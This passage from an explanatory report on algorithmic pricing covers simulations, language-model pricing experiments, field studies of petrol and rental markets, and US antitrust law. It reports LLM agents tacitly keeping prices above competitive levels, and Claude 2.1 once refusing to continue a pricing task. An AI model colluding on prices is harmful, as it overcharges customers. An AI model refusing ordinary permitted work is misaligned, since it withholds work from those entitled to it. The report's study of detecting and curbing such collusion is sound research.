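Unequal costs made a larger difference. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the lower-cost firm chose less collusive policies, mostly with the slowest learning rate. The higher-cost firm usually chose a robust policy to protect itself, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues found an index of 76% with even more unequal costs, 1 and 0.5, but their sellers could not choose a different algorithm.

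Luo and colleagues also varied how optimistic the agents' initial profit estimates were. They rescaled each table so that its highest value matched the profit from lasting collusion, the profit from competition, or a level halfway between. The rescaling did not change which price had the highest value in each situation, so an optimistic and a pessimistic agent could start with the same policy and differ only in their profit estimates.

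When firms could choose between optimistic and halfway tables, the equilibrium contained only robust policies with halfway tables, and the index was lower. Luo and colleagues left fully pessimistic agents out of this comparison because those agents rarely changed their tables. They interpret low starting values as a belief that the rival is unlikely to collude. The update rule suggests a more mechanical explanation, which is that an agent with high starting values keeps searching when profits fall below them, while an agent with low starting values soon stops.

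Simulations with language models also had equilibria with high prices, as did simulations with UCB, a learning method that favours prices it has seldom tried. UCB agents colluded more than Q-learning agents, but a Q-learning agent with a random start was the most profitable choice against most UCB agents.

### From self-play to copied prices

These simulations show that the final price can depend on the starting policy. But no agent started from incumbents' prices or was penalized for departing from its starting policy, so the simulations do not show that copying incumbents entrenches their prices.

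Agents that train by playing each other, as Luo and colleagues' did, try prices in all 225 situations and learn how much profit follows. Posted rates don't cover all of those situations or include profits. Developers who wanted a new hotel's Q-learning agent to start by copying posted rates would therefore have to choose its starting Q-values themselves. Luo and colleagues showed, by rescaling these values, that they can affect the outcome even if the starting prices are the same.

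Pessimistic values could also have the opposite effect for a hotel that copies a cartel. Luo and colleagues' agents began with unfamiliar rivals, and their policies often fitted together badly, so agents that settled quickly were likely to earn low profits. A hotel that enters at the cartel's price would earn high profits from its first night if the incumbents kept their prices up. An agent that expected little would then have no reason to look for a better price and might never try to undercut them, much like Chica and colleagues' sellers, which stay at the first price that earns them something.

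The incumbents could still undercut the newcomer, or respond badly to its arrival. In another of Calvano and colleagues' experiments, one seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The index fell below 60%, punishments were mild, and price cuts were often profitable. This weakened collusion more than any other change to the market they tried. But their entrant had to learn its prices by trial and error, and one that already charged the incumbents' price when it arrived might disrupt their pricing less.

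## Experiments with language models that set prices

A Q-learning agent starts with values that its developers choose. A large language model starts with something similar from its training text, which includes business advice, economics and records of past prices. If that text favours high, stable prices, the model may set such prices even in a market whose sellers it was never trained to copy.

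In several experiments, language models have set prices above competitive levels, but the results don't show why. The models may be following a habit from training, or they may be inferring from the market's history that price cuts are unprofitable. Unlike a strategy, which should change when rivals do, a habit could persist in markets where it makes no sense.

### What the models know in advance

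Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, then train it further to give answers that people prefer. Fish and colleagues report that about 40% of the text behind GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, came from curated sources such as books and Wikipedia, and the rest came from the wider web. Companies have disclosed less about later models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) note that training collections include textbook treatments of oligopoly, which a model may use without being told to.

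Models show some of this knowledge before they have seen any market data. When Fish and colleagues asked new pricing agents whether charging less than a competitor usually sells more, the agents answered yes every time. The second stage of training matters too. In two of three trial runs, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue setting prices, once explaining that its advice might help manipulate prices.

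Fish and colleagues do not establish what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular documents. Cao and Hu suggest that general-purpose models would tend to set high prices from the start, but this relies on the same untested link between a model's training and its pricing.

### GPT-4 in a two-seller market

Fish and colleagues ran the first pricing experiment with language models in December 2023 and January 2024. They used Calvano and colleagues' market, where cost is 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Both sellers used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

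In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its cost, the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer, and the two agents could communicate only through prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The cautious prompt added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The exploratory prompt suggested risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation or retaliation.

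Each prompt had 21 runs. With the exploratory prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the collusion index calculated from average profit was about 55%. The cautious prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The agents reached these prices and profits within 300 rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle.

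The result also held when demand varied at random and when one seller's product was better. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average. Its profits correspond to an index of about 43%.

When one seller had the cautious prompt and the other the exploratory one, both still charged more than the competitive price. The cautious seller charged more than the exploratory one and earned less, so its owner would have had a reason to change the prompt.

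### Price wars that might never have come

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned one, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the cautious prompt.

Written reasons can be misleading, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. These effects are small, about 4% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price, but they show that the notes influence the next price.

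Fish and colleagues also estimated how agents respond to each other's price changes. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the cautious prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and the response faded gradually. They interpret this as reward and punishment, and the pattern was stronger with the cautious prompt than with the exploratory one.

Even so, the rival's response to price cuts looks too weak to justify the agents' caution. A rough calculation from the demand formula shows that a small, permanent cut from a price of 1.80 raises a seller's profit unless the rival eventually matches about two thirds of it. The estimates imply that the rival would match only about a fifth. Unless the agents respond much more sharply to large cuts, they were avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have started. Their caution looks more like a habit than a well-founded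 strategy, although an agent could learn how its rival responds only by trying a cut. Fish and colleagues measured ordinary price movements, which are weaker evidence than the forced cuts in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt, and found that it behaved differently. With the cautious prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the exploratory prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. By the same arithmetic as before, Garra's estimates imply that a DeepSeek agent eventually matches about 95% of a rival's price cut, which would be enough to deter the cut. However, two prices that drift together for some other reason would produce similar estimates.

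### Sellers with different goals, data and software

The two sellers in these experiments usually had the same model, instructions and information. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and limited some agents' access to competitors' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
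|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one frozen Q-learning agent | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

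Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle.

The increase with three sellers may be partly due to a change in the competitive price, which is the benchmark. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four, mainly because the competitive price falls when there are more sellers. If Keppo and colleagues' market behaves similarly, a larger percentage above the competitive price need not mean that the sellers came closer to the monopoly price.

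The two short-sighted agents used the same model with a different goal, and they priced competitively. If the model set high prices regardless of its instructions, their prices would have stayed high. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the instruction had almost no effect. The average price was 1.69 with and without it, and the agents wrote about price wars more often when they received it. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future may have outweighed the advice to care less about it.

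### Four models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* put four sellers in a version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed. Every combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows some of the averages for the last 50 rounds.

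| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The negative index for GPT does not indicate competition. Those sellers drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost too many customers.

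Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini sellers raised the price in a market with DeepSeek, while Claude and DeepSeek colluded less together than the average of their separate markets. Prices came close to the competitive level only with all four models in the market. The differences between individual mixtures are weak evidence at best, because there were seven mixtures to compare and only 20 runs of each, but the price drop with all four models was similar in both halves of the data.

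In the markets that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, Gemini kept the price up but DeepSeek profited more. Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent gap gave DeepSeek an index of 87%, against 59% for Gemini. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price in the round after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. Because the models retaliated so rarely, it is doubtful that the high prices were self-enforcing.

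The opening prices are the most direct evidence that the models have built-in pricing tendencies. Before seeing any history, Gemini charged exactly 3.00 in all 220 of its starts, and Claude charged exactly 2.50 in every one of its starts. DeepSeek's and GPT's opening prices varied.

The models may have picked a midpoint instead of drawing on remembered markets. The instructions gave a cost of 1 and allowed prices from 0 to 5. Claude's 2.50 is the middle of that range, and Gemini's 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the upper limit. An experimenter could check this explanation by changing the upper limit.

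The opening price sometimes lasted. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. According to the demand formula, if one seller had cut its price to 1.90 while the others stayed at 3.00, it would have earned about fifteen times as much in that round. Yet the agents wrote in their notes that they were in a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. They kept a bad starting price because they stopped experimenting too soon. Some Q-learning simulations similarly end at prices that depend on how they started.

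### The same model with different information

Prices can also change a lot while the model stays the same. *How language model agents reshape price competition* describes experiments in which two Gemini 3 Flash agents sold identical products, so the cheaper seller got every customer. The sellers' cost was 0.10, customers would pay up to 0.36, and the competitive prices were 0.126 or less.

In one setup, each agent saw the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a price every round. These agents kept prices high, and customers got only 15% of the gains from trade. In another, each agent saw only a summary of its own results at different prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it chose a probability for each price, and software drew prices at random using those probabilities. Prices fell close to the competitive level, and customers got 95% of the gains.

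Further tests in Fish and colleagues' market changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. Asking for a distribution of prices instead of a single price made little difference. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Combining all the changes, including less frequent decisions, reduced that amount to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

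Gemini's training therefore did not tie it to a particular price level. It may still have taught Gemini a habit, such as not starting a price war when it can see a competitor's prices, that doesn't apply when those prices are hidden. The agents' notes fit this idea. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96–99% of the notes discussed the opponent, compared with 3–6% when agents saw only summaries of their own results.

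Hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. The seller mentioned earlier could not see its rival's price, but it learned to charge a little less and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

A faster-learning rival could bring down a language-model agent's high price. One agent faced a learning algorithm that used the agent's visible price to calculate what every alternative would have earned. The algorithm charged slightly less than the agent and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent lowered its price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. A simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one helped to push prices up instead. The agent matched the rule's price from the third round, and because every tie counted as a sale, the rule kept raising its price. By round 21 both sellers were charging the maximum.

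### Instructions that learn

A firm can also let software rewrite an agent's instructions after each trial. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested this with two GPT-5.2 agents in four simulated markets. After each set of 30-round trials, another language model read the records and revised a strategy guide that both agents used. The guide could not contain specific prices or secret signals.

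The agents charged more than the competitive price even without the guide. Three revisions of the guide hardly changed total profit, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level. The guides' instructions were to keep a stable discount to competitors' prices, avoid ties and raise prices when rivals did. The new behaviour also appeared in four markets that were not used for the revisions. Tian did not test ways of lowering prices, and the evidence for better coordination comes from a few short markets.

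The strategy guide works like a prior that people can read. If a vendor wrote such a guide from a cartel's records and gave it to every hotel in town, the cartel's methods could spread without any change to the language model.

### A test in which prices fell

*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a Keystone consultancy study by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, used the same market and cautious prompt as Fish and colleagues, but with the later OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3-mini. It ran eight two-seller markets for each model, for 3,000 rounds instead of 300. Fish and colleagues had found high prices, but in this study prices generally settled at the competitive level. The o3-mini agents reached that level in 500 to 700 rounds, while the GPT-4o agents took longer and sometimes did not reach it.

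Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more capable models adjust to competition faster. Fish and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still charged high prices, which counts against that explanation. Run length may matter more. A 300-round experiment would have ended before the o3-mini agents reached the competitive price, and nobody knows whether the GPT-5.2 agents would have kept their prices high for another 500 rounds.

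However, high prices do not always fall over time. In trial runs for the four-model experiment, prices were almost the same in rounds 251 to 300 as in rounds 151 to 200. Even where prices do eventually fall, 500 rounds is well over a year for a seller that changes its price once a day.

### Separating habit from strategy

An experimenter could test whether a model's high prices reflect a learned habit by keeping every payoff the same but describing the task without sellers, prices or customers. If the model then chose the equivalent of a lower price, the business setting must have contributed to the high prices.

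None of these studies ran the full test, but some ran smaller versions. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10. Garra did the same and found no significant difference between the scales. Fish and colleagues also put GPT-4 agents in auctions, where bidders gain by jointly keeping bids low. Competition would have left the agents with nothing, but they earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their instructions emphasised the benefits of low payments, and 0.6% when the instructions emphasised winning. So the models do not simply favour large numbers, but the auction was still a familiar business setting.

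Changing the price history an agent sees would test how much its market influences its pricing. The experiments with hidden prices and summaries did part of this by removing information. A more direct test would give two copies of a model the same costs and customers but different invented price histories, one from a competitive market and one from a cartel. If only the copy with the cartel's history priced high, and kept doing so after seeing its own results, the history would have caused the difference. This test would also be the closest language-model equivalent of the hotel that learns from incumbents' rates.

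Researchers need models that differ only in their training data to test the effect of training. Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek also differ in size, design and later training, so comparing them cannot identify what causes differences in their prices. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of an open model further on a cartel's prices and another on competitive prices, then give both the same instructions. None of the studies here did this. The closest is Tran and Yu's experiment, in which training on profit lowered a small model's very high price to about the competitive level. It shows that further training can remove an inherited price, but not which text produced that price.

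### Attempts to bring prices down

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Fish and colleagues got an assurance from GPT-4 that it would not help sellers collude, but such assurances are not enough. Garra tested a warning that the market was being monitored and two stronger measures, each in seven runs of DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the results for the cautious prompt.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
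|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Financial penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The warning removed somewhat more than half of the increase above the competitive price. Other tests of instructions have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded when told to avoid collusion. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while an external enforcement mechanism did.

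Garra's penalty grew with the size and duration of a seller's overcharge. The agents were not told about it and observed only that high prices earned less than before. The penalty worked better than the warning, but to calculate it, a real regulator would have to know the competitive price, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

The third seller had the largest effect, even though it did not try to undercut anyone. Garra's entrant drew its prices at random around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, regardless of what the incumbents charged. Part of the fall in prices came from having another competitor, which is why the benchmark in the last row is lower, but the language models priced below even that benchmark. An entrant trained to copy the incumbents' high prices would put much less pressure on them.

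## Prices in markets that adopted pricing software

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the competitive price and can retrain the agents. Researchers who study real markets usually don't know the competitive price or what the pricing software learned from, and sometimes can't tell which sellers use it. They have to compare prices before and after adoption, or between sellers with and without the software.

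### German petrol stations

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Since 2013, stations there have had to report every price change to a government agency in real time, so both researchers and rival stations have an unusually full record of prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first field study of how pricing software affects competition.

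Assad and colleagues had no record of which stations bought pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the version that the journal accepted. For each station, the team tracked four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of its responses to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

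A well-run station might both buy pricing software and earn more for reasons unrelated to it. The team therefore estimated the software's effect from only the part of a station's adoption that could be predicted by the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by about 15%.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and they ended up almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported a similar increase of 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, for pairs of stations. The 28% figure that Cao and Hu and others quote comes from a still earlier working paper by the same authors.

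The results suggest that the software weakened competition, because if it had only helped stations to predict demand, stations with no rivals and single adopters in a pair should have gained too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The study identified adopters partly by their faster responses, so some increase in speed is expected, but that doesn't explain why only the response to cuts changed. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a pair adopted, which the team interpreted as a sign that the algorithms had gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

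Some brands may instead have changed their pricing policy at many stations in 2017, which could have produced both the abrupt changes and the higher margins without any new software. Comparing brands would not rule this out. The team also couldn't see whether competing stations used the same vendor.

According to the vendors' promotional material, which Clark and Ershov describe, the software first trains on past prices, sales and costs, including competitors' prices, and then keeps learning from its own results. So these agents probably did start from existing market data. But a prior that preserves existing prices would leave margins unchanged, so it cannot by itself explain why they rose. Margins did stay the same in the first year and in markets with one adopter, but ordinary competition could explain that equally well. Any study of price changes after adoption has this difficulty, because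 a prior that preserves an inflated price produces no change.

### Apartment rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) searched industry surveys, press releases and social media for the names of American property managers that used pricing software, so they did not have to infer adoption from prices. They matched these names to yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. The dataset covered 37,216 buildings by 2019, and about a quarter of them had adopted pricing software by then. Nearly all adopters used YieldStar or LRO, which belonged to separate companies until RealPage, the owner of YieldStar, bought LRO in December 2017.

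Pricing software could change rents by helping each landlord respond to demand or by recommending the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. These explanations make different predictions for a downturn but not for a boom.

| Users compared with non-users | Downturn | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| If software improves responses to demand | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
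| If software coordinates its users | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
| What Calder-Wang and Kim found | Lower rents, fewer vacancies (2008–10) | Higher rents, more vacancies (2014–16) |

The downturn shows that the software did make rents more responsive to demand, which someone studying only the recovery could have mistaken for collusion. Because software can both improve responsiveness and support collusion, Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. This pattern fits collusion better than responsiveness to demand, which should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction, but higher local costs could also explain it.

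Calder-Wang and Kim then tested the two explanations with a model of renters' choices in ten cities. The model estimates how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent, and where they would go. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the markup that would maximise each landlord's own profit and the higher markup that would maximise the joint profit of all landlords using the same software. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two sets of implied costs. If landlords do set rents in one of these two ways, unexplained changes in the corresponding implied costs should be unrelated to factors that affect only the markup.

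Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better than independent profit maximisation among YieldStar users and among LRO users before the acquisition. The test found no significant coordination between the two groups, and it was inconclusive for the merged company. Markups under the two models differed by an average of $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Multiplied across the 4.2 million apartments using the software, that is about $1.3 billion a year, though Calder-Wang and Kim give about $1.5 billion.

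The test only shows which of two assumptions fits better, and Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they did not detect an act of coordination. Pooled information can also change rents even when every landlord maximises its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate that effect from collusion.

RealPage says that its software uses pooled rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to price, rather than simply following the rents of comparable buildings. If so, the software has no imitation prior in the sense used here. The more important question is whether it estimates how many tenants one building would lose by raising its rent alone, or how many all its users would lose by raising rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim could not determine which it estimates.

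The difference is large. In an earlier version of their study, the median building lost 4.79% of its demand if it alone raised its rent by 1%, while a general increase of 1% reduced total demand by only 1.93%. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) uses these two figures to estimate the cost of coordination. As the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains, the figure that applies to software users moves in a straight line from 4.79 to 1.93 as their share of the market rises from zero to 100%. At a share of one quarter, it is about 4.08. The standard markup rule is

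rent = cost ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ sensitivity),

so by a rough calculation, users' rents would be about 5% higher at that share than without coordination.

The Council's estimate is not independent evidence that the software raised rents, because the Council took its sensitivities from Calder-Wang and Kim and assumed that users coordinate. It also treated users of the two RealPage products as one group, although Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant coordination between the two groups. It did not try to measure the software's overall effect on rents, which includes any benefit from better responses to demand.

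### What landlords gain when buildings are nearly full

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at roughly 1.5% of rent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. They attribute the small effect to limited capacity. Full buildings cannot take tenants who leave a rival when it raises rent, so competition limits rents less and coordination adds little. American apartments were 94.3% occupied on average in February 2026.

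The argument rests on a model in Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*. Tenants arrive at random and stay for uncertain periods. Landlords either know only their own occupancy, see everyone's occupancy, or set rents to maximise joint profit. In the model, sharing occupancy data can intensify competition. Landlords cut rents when they see that rivals have vacancies and raise them when they see that rivals are full, and average rents fall. Better forecasts also lower rents, because landlords who are more certain of future demand have less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of a higher-paying tenant.

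Froeb and Tschantz computed these results rather than measuring actual rents, and they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The capacity argument may also be weaker for large buildings, which are the most likely to use the software. At 94.3% occupancy, a building with 200 apartments has about 11 vacancies, enough to take some of a rival's tenants. If sharing data mainly increased competition, neighbourhoods with more users of the same software should have had lower rents and fewer vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and more vacancies, although local costs may have contributed.

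*Dynamic Pricing with Uncertain Capacities*, by Janssen, Garcia and Shopova, models airlines and hotels that don't know how much their rivals have left to sell. In the model, this uncertainty severely limits their market power, and exchanging the information harms customers. Doane and colleagues' reassuring result may differ because of what happens to unsold capacity. They note that a hotel room left empty tonight earns nothing tomorrow, whereas an apartment rented today becomes available again when the tenant leaves. Their result may therefore not apply to a town whose hotels pool data through one vendor.

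### Online shops

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show how simple software can raise prices even when nobody colludes. They studied five large American online retailers that changed prices weekly, daily or within the hour. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones and charged substantially less. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown warned that software that looks competitive because the faster retailers charge less may still raise prices for everyone.

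The two hotels from the earlier example, with a competitive price of 4 and a monopoly price of 6, show how. Suppose one hotel sets its price weekly, and the other has software that always responds with its own most profitable price, which is 3 plus a quarter of its rival's. The slower hotel knows that its rival will match any price cut with a cut of its own, so its most profitable price rises to 4.29. The faster hotel undercuts it at 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive level, and both hotels earn more than the 32 they would earn under competition.

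In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that prices initially fell when online sellers adopted software that reacts to rivals' prices. Adopters cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow, and Musolff found these strategies effective.

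An agent that copied this market's prices would learn different pricing behavior depending on when its training data were collected. It would learn to set low prices from data on the early price war, but it could learn to raise prices at regular intervals from later data. It could learn these increases, or resets, by imitation alone because they appear in the posted prices, unlike the punishments that a stable cartel threatens but doesn't use.

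### Deployed systems that learn from existing prices

The clearest deployed example of price imitation is on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LLP*, describe a language model that suggests prices to millions of individual sellers. For each new item, the system looks up similar items listed in the previous 90 days and gives the model their descriptions and prices. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on about 580,000 listings to reproduce the price each seller had asked. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

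reward = [1 ÷ (1 + α × error²)] × share of relevant comparable items used,

where the error is the percentage gap between the suggested price and the seller's price, and α sets how strictly the reward treats it. Neither sales nor profit enters the reward. In the terms used earlier, this is close to pure copying, even though the second stage uses reinforcement learning.

In a ten-day test, the share of sellers who accepted the suggestion unchanged rose from 6% with the previous system to 17%. The total value of sales rose by 0.7%, and the rate at which views led to purchases rose by 1.4%. Wang and colleagues do not report whether prices went up or down. If the number of views was the same, the average sale was worth about 0.7% less, which could reflect lower prices or a change in which items sold. The previous system also based its suggestions on market prices, so the test could not show what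 happens when sellers stop imitating each other.

Prices on Xianyu could become circular because suggestions that sellers accept can serve as references for later ones. The likelier risk is that occasional bargains disappear, since a cartel among millions of people selling used phones is implausible. Wang and colleagues note that sellers in a hurry tend to charge less than the market reference. If these sellers accept the suggested price instead, buyers lose that discount.

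Alibaba's earlier agents on Tmall trained on specialists' past decisions before setting live prices, but they then priced differently from the specialists. In one of Liu and colleagues' field experiments, an agent chose discounts for 500 luxury products during a 15-day sale, while managers priced 2,000 similar products by hand. The managers often sold below cost and lost money overall. The agent made a profit, so it must have charged more relative to cost on average.

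In another experiment, with 1,000 everyday products, revenue per visitor grew about five times as much over the previous year for products the agents priced as for products managers priced. Liu and colleagues don't report price levels for either experiment. They describe no penalty for departing from the specialists' decisions after the initial training, although the agents had to stay within the historical price range. The results therefore show that an agent trained on past decisions can depart from them, but they don't show how a lasting penalty would affect it.

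### Prices after a cartel ends

A cartel's prices can stay in the training data for years after the cartel ends. Suppose a hotel in the two-price market trains an agent on five years of rates. If a cartel always priced high for the first four years and the hotels always priced low in the fifth, 80% of the recorded prices are high. With a penalty strength of β = 1 and a prior that ignores the date, the agent would price high about 71% of the time, a year after every other hotel had stopped doing so. A 90-day window like Xianyu's would exclude the cartel's prices within three months of its end, unless other sellers had copied them.

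Cartels can raise prices substantially above competitive levels. Clark and Ershov say the almost 40% increase in German petrol margins is in line with earlier estimates of the effect of coordination in petrol markets, including those from Clark and Houde's (2014) study of prices around the collapse of a petrol cartel.

After a cartel ends, prices may also stay high for reasons unrelated to software. Fagart and Boshoff (2026) modelled cartels that restrict capacity instead of fixing prices, for example by closing steel furnaces or agreeing not to add airline seats. Those capacity decisions outlast the cartel, according to a summary by CCLE, a South African research centre that Boshoff co-directs. With less capacity, the competitive price is higher, as in Friedrich and colleagues' simulations. An agent that copied the resulting prices might then be charging the competitive price for a market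 with reduced capacity, and removing the penalty would not lower that price.

Field data can show that prices rose after sellers adopted software, but no field study has isolated the effect of first training the software to imitate past pricing. Researchers could do this after a cartel is exposed, if only some sellers had trained their software on prices from the cartel years, by comparing how quickly the two groups' prices fell. They would need to know what data each seller's software had trained on, which they can't learn from posted prices or from the adoption records in these studies.

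## RealPage and the casino-hotel cases

Courts can order a software company to disclose how its product works, so lawyers can sometimes get information that field researchers lack. In the United States, renters, hotel guests and governments have sued over two pricing products, RealPage's software for apartments and Cendyn's for casino hotels. Most of these cases have settled or are still at an early stage. So far, the courts have ruled on what plaintiffs must allege, but not on whether the software raised prices.

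### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against price-fixing, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore show that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about Atlantic City hotels, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Sellers that separately arrive at the same price have not agreed, however high the price is. In the two-price market, both sellers may price high because each expects the other to punish a price cut. If they formed that expectation only by watching each other, they have not violated Section 1.

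The test for whether an agreement is unreasonable depends on the type of agreement. An agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, meaning courts presume the harm and do not weigh any benefits against it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires them to study the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

Shared pricing software can involve both types of agreement. A hotel's licence from a software vendor is an agreement between a supplier and a customer, so the rule of reason normally applies. If the hotels also agree with each other to follow the software, the arrangement is a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and their agreement is its "rim". Plaintiffs need to show a rim to get *per se* treatment.

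Price-fixers seldom leave written proof, so courts let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices are not enough, because independent competitors often respond to the same events in the same way. Plaintiffs also need what courts call "plus factors". The Third Circuit lists three main kinds:

- a motive to fix prices
- conduct that would be against a seller's interests in a competitive market
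- evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances

The first two are weak evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers, because a hotel that expects its rivals to match any discount has a good reason of its own not to offer one. Exchanging confidential information can support an inference that the sellers agreed, though the exchange is not illegal in itself.

Most rulings on pricing software have come at the start of a case. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they make an agreement plausible.

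### How RealPage used landlords' data

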